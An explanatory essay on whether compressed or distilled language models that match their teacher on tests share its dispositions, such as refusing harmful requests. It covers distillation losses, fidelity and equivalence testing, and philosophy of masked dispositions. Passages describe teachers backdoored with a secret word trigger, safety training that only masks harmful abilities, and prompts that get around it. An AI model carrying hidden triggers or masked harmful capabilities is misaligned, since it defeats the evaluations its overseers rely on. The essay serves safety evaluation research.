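# Does a Distilled Model That Matches Its Teacher on Tests Share Its Teacher's Dispositions?

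## Distillation and the argument from matching tests

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Students are usually smaller than their teachers, which makes them faster and cheaper to run. Developers commonly check the result by giving both models the same tests. If the scores match, people may infer that the student is disposed to act as the teacher would in every situation, including those no test covered. For example, they may expect it to refuse the same dangerous requests. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the training does and how much of the teacher's behaviour it passes on to the student.

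### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one. With $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$, the probability that token $i$ comes next is

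$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it. The software that runs the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 such draws. So what a model "does" on a prompt is really a probability distribution over possible answers, and one test run shows a single draw from it.

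The simplest way to train a model is on correct answers alone. Distillation uses the teacher's probabilities because they contain more information. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of an image classifier that has only a tiny chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck, but is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. The ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers contain information about how the teacher generalizes, which a label such as "car" leaves out.

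### The distillation loss

Training needs a number for how far the student is from the teacher, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a teacher distribution $p_T$ and a student distribution $p_S$ it is

$$D_{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_i p_T(i)\,\log\frac{p_T(i)}{p_S(i)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has just two tokens, "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives the tokens probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)$, or about $0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

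Swapping the two models in the example changes the result to 0.311. The version with the teacher first is the forward KL, and the other is the reverse KL. A student too small to copy its teacher exactly will learn different output probabilities depending on which one the developer minimizes. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) explain in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might produce, at the risk of putting probability on tokens the teacher would rarely choose, while reverse KL concentrates the student on the teacher's most likely tokens and makes its output less varied.

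The distillation loss averages the divergence over the $N$ positions in the training text. If $c_n$ is the text before position $n$, then

$$L = \tau^2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid c_n;\tau)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid c_n;\tau)\big)$$

with the same temperature in both models. Training leaves the teacher fixed and adjusts the student's weights in small steps to bring $L$ down. The factor $\tau^2$ is there because a higher temperature shrinks the gradients by about $1/\tau^2$; Hinton and colleagues put it in so that the loss would keep its weight beside a second term, which rewards correct answers. Many papers write the loss as a cross-entropy instead. That makes no difference to the training, as Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, since the cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the teacher's own entropy, a quantity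 the student cannot change.

This loss is insensitive to rare behaviour because it weights each token by the teacher's probability for it. Suppose the teacher gives "Sydney" one chance in 1,000 and the student gives it one in 100,000. The student's probability is a hundred times too low, yet the divergence is only 0.0036, about a sixtieth of its value in the first example. Raising the temperature to $\tau = 4$ increases the divergence for the same logits to 0.065, even before multiplying by $\tau^2$. Hinton and colleagues introduced the temperature to address this problem, but it is only a partial remedy. They point out that the teacher's own training hardly constrains its very negative logits, which may therefore be noise, and with a very small student they got better results at moderate temperatures than at high ones. Researchers often leave the temperature at 1 when training language models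 this way, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their students.

### Three types of distillation

The loss leaves open which text the two models are compared on, and not every method gives the student the teacher's full distribution.

In logit distillation, the student and the teacher process the same fixed text, and at each position the student receives the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the Australian example, it receives both the 0.9 and the 0.1. This method requires the teacher's logits, so developers mostly use it with models whose weights they hold.

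Sequence distillation trains the student on answers the teacher has written, and needs only their text. A single answer of "Canberra" doesn't show the student that the teacher gave "Sydney" a one in ten chance, though the proportion would begin to show over very many sampled answers. Kim and Rush (2016) introduced the method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They kept one high-scoring translation of each sentence. On their German and English data, the translation found by the simplest search held an average of 1.3% of the teacher's probability. A student trained this way, with half as many layers as its teacher and half as many units in each, still roughly matched the teacher's translation scores and ran ten times faster. A student can therefore come close to its teacher's scores after learning from only a very small part of the teacher's distribution.

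Both methods share a weakness, because they train the student on text it did not write. When the student runs on its own, it continues from its own tokens, so an early mistake can lead it into contexts unlike any in its training data. Song and Zheng cite a classical result on imitation that, in the worst case, a small error rate $\epsilon$ at each step can grow into a total error of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps.

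On-policy distillation addresses this by having the teacher score text that the student writes. If the student writes "Sydney", it receives the teacher's probabilities for what comes next, which a transcript of the teacher's own answers might never contain. Agarwal and colleagues found that this worked better than either fixed-text method for summarization, translation and arithmetic with small language models. However, Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance after a mistaken passage that it would not have written itself. The student is also supervised only in contexts that its own writing produces, so the loss does not reflect what the teacher would do in situations the student never enters during training.

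### Quantization and pruning

Distillation is one way to compress a model so that it takes fewer resources to run. Two other methods alter the original network directly.

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a current example. Most of these models' weights are in "experts", blocks of the network of which only a few run for any given token, and DeepSeek stores these weights as four-bit numbers. Such coarse rounding would degrade a model that hadn't been trained with it. In the later stages of training, DeepSeek therefore keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights but computes with the rounded values, so the model adapts to the loss of precision.

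Pruning deletes weights or whole neurons that are unimportant by some criterion, the simplest being that a weight is close to zero. It can also be combined with distillation. Kim and Rush pruned one of their distilled translation models to 13 times fewer parameters than the teacher, with a loss of 0.4 points of BLEU, the standard translation score.

The same question arises for quantized and pruned models, although they have no teacher in the strict sense. A developer who finds that one scores like the original still has to ask whether the two also match in ways the tests didn't measure.

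### Origins and present use

Distillation is older than current language models. In 2006 the best classifiers were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models that voted on each answer, which made them too slow and large for a search engine or a hearing aid. Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, showed how to replace such an ensemble with one smaller, faster model. Nine years later, Hinton and colleagues named the technique distillation and added the temperature. They wrote that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its weights, but that a more abstract view identifies it with the mapping from inputs to outputs, which a quite different network could also implement. Much of the appeal of inferring shared dispositions from matching tests comes from this more abstract view.

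Developers now use distillation for two purposes, and the first is still to make small models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's largest Qwen3 models went through four stages of post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), while the lightweight ones learned from larger models, using a tenth of the GPU hours. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on the related models that also take images, describes two phases of distillation. The student first trains on answers written by teachers, then writes its own and aligns its logits with the teacher's. DeepSeek-R1's smaller versions and Google's Gemma 3 were also made by distillation, as Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) note in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*.

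The second purpose, prominent in 2026, is merging. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and other domains, then distilled more than ten of them into one student on-policy, using the reverse KL over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar merger of seven specialists, but the student receives only one number for each token it writes, the log probability that the relevant specialist gave to that token. Song and Zheng explain that such a signal can lower the probability of a token that the teacher disfavours without indicating which token should replace it.

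Merging also makes "the teacher" ambiguous. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two experts, one for reasoning and agentic tasks (those in which the model takes actions over many steps) and one for helpfulness, safety and conversational behaviour. The type of task determines which expert supervises the student, so the agentic expert would presumably supervise the student's response to a harmful request that turns up halfway through an agentic task. A claim that the student shares its teacher's caution is therefore unclear unless it specifies which expert is meant.

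### The argument

A disposition is, roughly, a stable feature of a system that determines what the system would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise.

1. The student and the teacher agree on the tests.
2. Agreement on the tests shows agreement in the conditions that matter.
3. Agreement in those conditions amounts to shared dispositions.
4. So the student has the teacher's dispositions.

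A developer would want the conclusion because the teacher's safety evidence would then cover the student too, with no need to gather it again for every smaller or merged version. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar desire for well-established properties of large models, such as robustness, to carry over to smaller models so that people can safely deploy those instead.

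The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first three lines has to accept the fourth. The second line also has some experimental support. Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits after removing every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 98.6% of them after the experimenters raised a single parameter that set how readily it answered "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. So a student can match its teacher on a kind of input that it never trained on. It is unclear how far this carries over from digits to a language model's conduct.

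The argument might fail because training and testing cover only a tiny part of the contexts the student will encounter, and the two models may differ in the rest. Stanton and colleagues found that students often differ considerably from their teachers on ordinary held-out data, even when both networks have the same architecture and the student could therefore have matched the teacher exactly. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to behave normally unless a prompt contained a secret trigger, which in one version was the common words "name", "difference" and "many" scattered through the prompt. The teachers refused to answer at least 99% of triggered prompts. After distillation on a public set of everyday instructions, students trained on the teachers' text refused at most 3% of triggered prompts, while those trained on the teachers' logits refused between 19% and 85.5%. A test set without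 the trigger would have given a developer little reason to suspect that any of these students differed from its teacher.

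## What it means for a student to match its teacher

The argument's first premise is that the student and the teacher agree on the tests. "Agree" can mean at least four things, some much stronger than others. The two models may have the same average score. They may give the same answer to each item. They may give every possible answer nearly the same probability, so that the average KL divergence between them is small. Or they may have exactly the same output distribution on every possible input, which is full behavioural equivalence. Developers mostly report average scores, and two models with the same average score can still disagree a great deal.

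### Equal scores

Suppose a teacher and its student each get 90 questions right on a 100-question test. If they miss the same ten questions, they may agree on everything. If they have no misses in common, only one of them is right on 20 of the questions, so they agree on 80. Two models with accuracies $a$ and $b$ must agree on at least a fraction $a + b - 1$ of the items, because they must both be right on at least that many. This minimum drops quickly as tests get harder. Two models that each score 99% agree on at least 98% of items, but two that each score 60% might agree on only 20%.

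The same arithmetic applies to a safety test. If a teacher and its student each refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests, the five requests the student complies with could all be different from the teacher's five. A developer who used the teacher's failures to predict the student's would then be wrong about all five.

High scores also produce agreement between unrelated models. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the best on at most 60% of items, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. This doesn't make the middle model a better copy, since neither model learned anything from the best one.

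### Agreement and divergence

Stanton and colleagues therefore separate fidelity, which is how closely a student's outputs agree with its teacher's, from generalization, which is how well the student does on new data of the kind it trained on. They measure fidelity in two ways. For test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the average top-1 agreement is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_j p_T(j \mid x_i) = \arg\max_j p_S(j \mid x_i)\Big]$$

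where $\arg\max$ picks out the most probable answer and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two picks are the same and 0 otherwise. The average predictive KL is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)$$

The KL divergence compares the whole distributions, so it is usually more demanding than top-1 agreement, but a good value on one doesn't guarantee a good value on the other. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and the student gave it 0.6. Their top-1 agreement is perfect, yet the student will answer "Sydney" four times as often as the teacher. If the teacher instead gives "Canberra" 0.51 and the student gives it 0.49, the divergence is only 0.0008, but their most probable answers differ.

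Averaging KL over tokens can also hide where the models differ. An average of 0.01 over 100 tokens could come from a divergence of 0.01 at every token, or of 1 at a single token and 0 at the rest. If that token determines whether a model answers or refuses, the two models may behave quite differently on that prompt.

Sampling makes agreement harder to interpret. A teacher that answers "Canberra" nine times in ten, and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, agrees with itself on only 82% of pairs of draws ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). A perfect copy would do no better. A developer who compares sampled answers should first measure how often the teacher agrees with itself. Always taking the most probable token removes this randomness, but small differences then accumulate over a long answer. If two models have a 1% chance of choosing different tokens at each position, independently of other positions,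 the chance that their 500-token answers are identical is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Many of those differences will be harmless changes of wording. For long answers, comparing the feature that matters, such as whether the model refused, is more useful than comparing every token.

A student is fully behaviourally equivalent to its teacher if $p_S(\cdot \mid x) = p_T(\cdot \mid x)$ for every input $x$. Both models would then have the same expected score on any test. Developers can't establish this equivalence by testing, because no test set contains every input, and even two equivalent models might compute their outputs differently.

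### Students that could have matched their teachers

Stanton and colleagues started with an easy case. They trained a small network, LeNet-5, on 200 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and it reached about 85% accuracy. They then distilled it into a network with the same architecture, using MNIST's 60,000 training images and up to 700,000 more from a related set of handwritten characters. The student came to agree with the teacher on over 99% of test images. This is much better evidence of fidelity than matching accuracy would be, because the teacher was wrong on about 15% of those images and the student must have copied nearly all of its mistakes.

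The result was very different for ResNet-56, a deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The student again had the teacher's architecture, so a perfect copy was possible. Adding images from a generative model to the distillation data raised the student's agreement with its teacher on the test set, but agreement stayed below 80%. When there was little distillation data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the two disagree on some images. The student lost this advantage as its fidelity improved.

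Students also disagreed with their teachers on other datasets despite having similar scores. On IMDB film reviews, which a network had to classify as positive or negative, the teacher scored 79.4% and the student 80.4%, but they disagreed on 13.5% of the reviews. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the teacher scored 74.8% and the student 75.3%, but they disagreed on 14.5% of the images.

Some of the remaining agreement had little to do with copying. To measure how much, Stanton and colleagues used the same procedure to train another student from a different, independently trained teacher, then compared that student with the original teacher. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, it often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as the student trained to copy that teacher did. Without this control, an agreement rate such as 85% can look like evidence of successful copying when it mostly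 reflects two competent models classifying the same pictures correctly.

One hypothesis for why the students failed to match their teachers was that the distillation data was too limited to distinguish a faithful student from an unfaithful one. If so, more varied data should help, and it did slightly. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, the best augmentation method, which blends pairs of images, gave 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature. Distilling on images that the teacher had never seen also improved fidelity a little, but the best agreement in that experiment was only around 85%.

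The evidence much more strongly supported the other hypothesis, that training fails to find a student that matches the teacher even on the distillation data. With 50,000 synthetic images added, the ResNet-56 student agreed with its teacher on only 95% of its training images. Under the heaviest augmentation, agreement was 60%. Training a smaller network, ResNet-20, for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the training images from 79% to only 83%.

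Stanton and colleagues then started the ResNet-20 student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights $\theta_T$ and random weights $\theta_R$:

$$\theta_S = \lambda\,\theta_T + (1 - \lambda)\,\theta_R$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, training settled on a poor solution. At 0.375, the student's agreement with the teacher jumped to nearly 100%. Starting the student from the teacher's untrained weights made no measurable difference to test agreement (77.1%, against 77.2% from a random start). So good solutions existed, but the optimizer only found them when it started fairly close to the trained teacher. This gives some reason to expect higher fidelity from quantization than from distillation, since a quantized model starts with the original's trained weights and a distilled student usually doesn't. Stanton and colleagues did not test that comparison.

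### Fidelity in language models

These networks were small, and most classified images. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, looked for the same gap in language models, with students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation raised scores, improving the smallest student's results on mathematical problems by about 10%. Students could also agree closely with their teacher on final answers. Small students of a 14-billion-parameter teacher reached 89.1% agreement on one set of simple arithmetic problems and 94.5% on another.

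Across students, however, agreement with the teacher was a poor predictor of performance. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two on four of six mathematics tests, and a negative correlation on the others ($-0.63$ and $-0.37$, on a scale from $-1$ to 1). The negative values are surprising, because a student that scores close to a very accurate teacher has to agree with it on most items. They are less surprising if "student performance" here means the improvement due to distillation, as it does elsewhere in the paper.

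They also compared the reasoning that the models wrote out before answering, using BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. The correlation between this overlap and the students' performance was close to zero on most of the mathematics tests (0.01 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems). The measure is crude, because a low overlap might mean either that the student solved the problem differently or that it described the same solution in other words. Either way, a student's good answers don't show that it reasons as its teacher does.

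Fidelity and accuracy are more closely linked when the student has little data. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical students, one on the teacher's outputs and one on correct labels, with as little as 2% of the teacher's data. On CIFAR-100 with a tenth of the data, the distilled student was 25 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on labels. Across datasets and amounts of data, the gain in accuracy came with a gain in agreement with the teacher. They suggest revising Stanton and colleagues' conclusion to say that most of the benefit of distillation comes with agreement with the teacher, but that perfect agreement, which none of their students achieved, is unnecessary.

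Whether a student appears to match its teacher also depends on who or what tests it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined openly available models that developers had trained on ChatGPT's answers, a form of sequence distillation. Evaluations by crowd workers did not readily reveal the differences between the imitations and ChatGPT. The imitations had acquired much of ChatGPT's style and persona, and they followed instructions better than before, but they still fell well short of it in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. These models are now obsolete, but any test that mainly rewards style can mislead a developer in the same way. A persona is arguably closer to a disposition than coding skill is, so the result leaves some hope that caution will transfer, though a student could also learn to sound cautious without refusing the same requests as its teacher.

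### Changed answers in compressed models

A quantized model ought to match its original more easily than a distilled model matches its teacher, because it starts from the original's weights. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantization schemes on seven standard tests, mostly with Llama 2 and Yi chat models. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%. Yet with every scheme except the most conservative, a substantial share of answers, up to 13.6%, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips. They don't count changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have added 20 to 40% to the number of flips on multiple-choice tests.

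The flips nearly cancel out, which is surprising. Random changes should lower a model's score, since it has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and a wrong answer to a four-option question can become right in only one way. Dutta and colleagues explain the near balance by the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. Under one four-bit scheme, 13.2% of this model's wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of its right ones.

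If flips occur mostly where the original model was nearly undecided, many of them probably reflect only small changes in the underlying probabilities. Dutta and colleagues call a flip only a warning, which may or may not show up as worse performance in use. But they did find signs of visible change in longer answers. On a dialogue test that GPT-4 scored out of ten, the same Llama 2 model's score fell from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the quantization scheme. When they asked a four-bit version for a story beginning with a given sentence, it began with a different one. The scores are weaker evidence for smaller models, some of which did better after quantization, probably because GPT-4's judgments were noisy.

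More recent work separates the number of changed answers from their direction. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, examined 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. On a test of $N$ prompts, let $V$ be the number that exactly one of the two models gets right, and let $f$ be the fraction of those that the quantized model gets right. Then

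$$\text{score}_{\text{quantized}} = \text{score}_{\text{original}} + \frac{V(2f - 1)}{N}$$

If the two models differ on 100 of 1,000 prompts and $f$ is one half, their scores are identical. If $f$ is 0.45, the quantized model scores one percentage point lower. A tenth of the outcomes differ in both cases, but readers can't tell this from the change in score.

Across all versions, those with a larger KL divergence from the original tended to score lower (the rank correlation was $-0.72$ for Qwen and $-0.86$ for Devstral), mostly because of the badly degraded versions. Among versions close to the original, which developers are most likely to use, the correlation fell to 0.00 for Qwen and a non-significant $-0.24$ for Devstral. KL divergence still correlated with $V$ in this group, strongly for Qwen (0.94) and moderately for Devstral (0.55). It is therefore a poor guide to which of two good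 versions is better, but a more useful guide to how far each departs from the original. Departures in both directions matter for the argument from matching tests, because a student that corrects 50 of its teacher's mistakes and makes 50 new ones gets the same score but answers 100 questions differently.

The same KL can correspond to different numbers of changed token choices. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models with their originals and measured how often the most probable next token changed on the same text. A small disturbance of size $\epsilon$ shifts the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to $\epsilon$, but the KL grows as $\epsilon^2$. The share of changed tokens is therefore roughly the square root of the KL multiplied by a factor, which Felicio found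 to range from 0.130 to 0.565 depending on the model and the text. An average KL of 0.01 could thus mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens changed.

Felicio recommends a different measure, the total variation distance, averaged over tokens:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \big|p_T(j) - p_S(j)\big|$$

In Felicio's data, the share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of cases between 0.89 and 1.29. This holds only on average. In the "Canberra" example, the total variation is 0.3, although both models have the same top answer. Still, a developer who sees a total variation of 0.03 can infer, without knowing much about the text, that about 3% of token choices changed. She doesn't claim that this predicts how many finished answers change, or how much those changes matter.

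### Testing for equivalence

Developers often claim that a student matches its teacher because they found no significant difference between the two. This is weak evidence, because an ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising were it true. If the sample is small enough, the test will rarely reject the assumption, even when the models differ.

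Suppose a developer gives 100 harmful prompts to both models. Both refuse 81 of them, the teacher alone refuses 9, the student alone refuses 4, and neither refuses the other 6. The teacher's refusal rate is 90% and the student's is 85%. Write $b$ and $c$ for the 9 and the 4, and $n$ for the number of prompts. The difference in rates and its approximate standard error are

$$D = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

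which gives 5 points and about 3.6 points. The difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. But the 95% confidence interval runs from $-2$ to 12 points, so the data are also compatible with a student that refuses 12 points less often than its teacher.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the models match. Before collecting data, the developer chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest acceptable difference. The standard method, two one-sided tests, starts by assuming that the models differ by at least $\delta$. One test evaluates the hypothesis that the true difference is $\delta$ or more, and the other evaluates the hypothesis that it is $-\delta$ or less. The developer may claim equivalence only if both hypotheses are rejected. With each test at the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between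 $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

If the margin is 2 points and, out of 2,000 prompts, the teacher alone refuses 60 and the student alone refuses 50, the refusal rates differ by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.52. The difference is $(2 - 0.5)/0.52$, or about 2.9, standard errors from the upper margin and $(0.5 + 2)/0.52$, or about 4.8, from the lower one. Both distances exceed the critical value of 1.645, so the refusal rates are equivalent within 2 points. The smaller test could hardly have shown this, because even if the two models had refused equally often, with six refusals unique to each, the 90% interval would have extended almost 6 points either way.

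A difference can also be both statistically significant and small enough to count as equivalence. With 100,000 prompts and the same proportions, the difference of 0.5 points would be highly significant and still well inside the 2-point margin. Whether that margin is sensible depends on how much risk is acceptable rather than on statistics, because it allows up to 20 additional harmful answers per thousand harmful requests.

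Two models can have equivalent rates and still choose differently on individual prompts. In the test with 2,000 prompts, the models chose differently on 110 (5.5%). A developer who wants to claim agreement on individual prompts should set a limit on this disagreement rate rather than on the difference between the models' overall rates. A one-sided test is enough because the disagreement rate can't be negative. Here it would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the models disagree on less than about 6.4% of such prompts.

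A student that passes such a test is test-equivalent to its teacher on the chosen measure, within the chosen margin. The statistical result extends to untested prompts only if the tested prompts were drawn at random from the same population, so it gives no assurance about other kinds of prompts.

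## What a disposition is, and when two models share one

The argument's third premise, that agreement in the conditions that matter amounts to shared dispositions, would need a defence even if a developer could somehow establish full behavioural equivalence between a student and its teacher. On some accounts of dispositions, two models could do the same thing in every situation and still be disposed differently. The reasons come from a long dispute in philosophy about what makes a glass fragile.

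### The simple conditional analysis

A glass can sit in a cupboard for fifty years without breaking and be fragile the whole time. It seems to count as fragile because it would break if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the simplest definition of this kind the simple conditional analysis: $x$ is disposed to do $M$ in condition $C$ if and only if $x$ would do $M$ were $C$ to hold.

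For a language model, $C$ might be that a user asks how to build a bomb, and $M$ that the model refuses. Since models sample their answers, the conditional has to be about a probability, for example that the model would refuse 95% of the time.

If this analysis is correct, the third premise is trivially true, because two models that would act alike in $C$ satisfy the same conditional, and having the disposition is just satisfying that conditional. However, most philosophers who work on dispositions now think the analysis needs at least some repair, because of three kinds of counterexample.

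### Finks, masks and mimics

C. B. Martin published the first kind of counterexample in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. In Martin's example, a dead wire is connected to a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just before contact. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so the analysis wrongly counts it as live. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever a conductor comes near. A device that changes a disposition just when the disposition would have shown itself is called a fink.

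A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird gave the example of a glass in protective packing. It wouldn't break if someone struck it, yet it seems as fragile as before.

A mimic makes an object behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. In David Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a nearby person who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. So the dish would break if struck, even though it isn't fragile.

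In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a language model with a perfect content filter, a separate program that catches every harmful output before the user sees it. They conclude that the model keeps its general ability to produce the harmful output but lacks the ability in that deployment, because the filter masks it. One could equally call the filter a mimic of caution, since the system looks from outside like a model that declines. A fink would be a service that loads a safer set of weights whenever a dangerous question arrives.

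This matters for distillation because developers often have access to a teacher only through a company's service. If they train a student on the answers of a filtered service, the student may learn to refuse where the teacher itself would have complied. The student's outputs would match the service's, but the student's caution would be in its weights, while the service's would be only in the filter. Developers therefore need to be clear about whether they are comparing the student with the teacher or with the filtered service. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* with the example of a glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, and an evaluator must be careful not to measure the glass and the box together.

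### Attempts to repair the analysis

Lewis proposed a more complicated definition: $x$ is disposed to do $M$ in $C$ if $x$ has an intrinsic property $B$ such that, if $C$ held and $x$ kept $B$ for long enough, $C$ and $B$ would together cause $x$ to do $M$. An intrinsic property is one that an object has regardless of its surroundings. For the live wire, $B$ is having free electrons. They would make the wire conduct if it kept them, so it counts as live even when a fink is set to remove them. $B$ is the disposition's causal basis, which the simple analysis doesn't mention.

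Lewis's definition doesn't deal with masks, because a packed glass keeps its molecular structure when someone strikes it and still doesn't break. He answered by describing the disposition more exactly, as a disposition to break when struck without packing. Turyn objects in *On dispositional masks* that infinitely many things can mask a disposition, so nobody could finish the description. Turyn also objects that, if the laws of nature involve chance, even a complete description leaves some probability that the glass survives. This second objection is less of a problem for language models, because a probability can be part of the disposition. But the first is a serious problem for them, since nobody can list every phrase that might turn a refusal into compliance.

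David Manley and Ryan Wasserman avoid the list by counting cases. An object is disposed to do $M$ in $C$ if it would do $M$ in a suitable proportion of the specific situations in which $C$ holds. This definition fits how developers already report refusal rates, and under it one model can be more disposed to refuse than another. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is extremely hard to say how much each case should count.

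Suppose model A refuses all plainly worded harmful requests and half of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Model B refuses 90% of the plain requests and 80% of the jailbreaks. If a tenth of the cases are jailbreaks, A refuses 95% overall and B 89%. If half are jailbreaks, A refuses 75% and B 85%. Which model is more disposed to refuse depends on how much weight each kind of prompt gets, and the models themselves don't determine that.

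### Masks inside the model

A content filter is outside the model, as packing is outside a glass. Safety training changes the model's own weights, so if it masks a harmful tendency, the mask is intrinsic to the model. Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition can have an intrinsic mask.

Sungho Choi argues that an object isn't fragile if something inside it would stop it from breaking when struck. He imagines an object with the same microstructure as a fragile glass, plus a further intrinsic property that would remove this microstructure as soon as anything struck the object. He contrasts it with a triangle that would turn itself into a rectangle if anyone started to count its corners. That object is a triangle until someone starts counting. In Choi's view, something inside an object can interfere in this way with a property like shape, but not with a disposition.

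Randolph Clarke, Lauren Ashwell and others reject this view. Turyn stays neutral on the general question but mentions a case that seems to favour them. Being drunk is an intrinsic state that interferes with a person's capacities, yet it would be odd to say that a pianist loses the ability to play every time she drinks too much and gets it back the next morning. Choi explains some apparent cases of internal interference by saying that the disposition was only probabilistic. A footballer who drops the ball on the way to scoring had a certain chance of scoring, and this time he didn't. Turyn accepts that explanation for the footballer but not for intoxication. This seems right, since the pianist's failures aren't random. One identifiable state causes them, and they stop when it ends.

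Suppose a developer has trained a teacher so thoroughly that no prompt makes it give instructions for building a bomb, although the machinery that would produce them is still in its weights. Its student learned only from its refusals and ordinary answers, never acquired that machinery, and gives the same outputs on every input. On Choi's view, the teacher has no disposition to give the instructions, because what stops it is part of the teacher, so the two models are alike in this respect. If Clarke and Ashwell are right, the teacher may have the disposition in masked form, while the student lacks it. The third premise could therefore fail even under full behavioural equivalence, and whether it does depends on whether masks can be intrinsic.

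Current safety training is not this thorough. Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer, leaves most harmful abilities in place: it changes the weights relatively little, it penalizes large departures from the original model's outputs, a small amount of further training undoes it, and suitable prompts get around it. In their view, the training mainly makes the model less likely to try. The dispute about intrinsic masks hardly matters for such a model, since both sides can agree that it is disposed to do harm in response to prompts that get around the training.

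Harding and Sharadin also consider the hypothetical case in which the training works perfectly. They think one would then want to say that it had removed the ability, which agrees with Choi. But on their own account, a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it tried, and a model that never tries might still meet that condition. They suggest amending the account to count only actions the model is reasonably likely to take.

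*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead classes a capability as latent if prompting or steering (altering the model's internal activations while it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the model would need explicit training to gain it. By this definition, a capability could be latent even if no prompt ever revealed it, which is closer to Clarke and Ashwell's position. In the example, the capability to give the instructions might be latent in the teacher but would be absent in the student.

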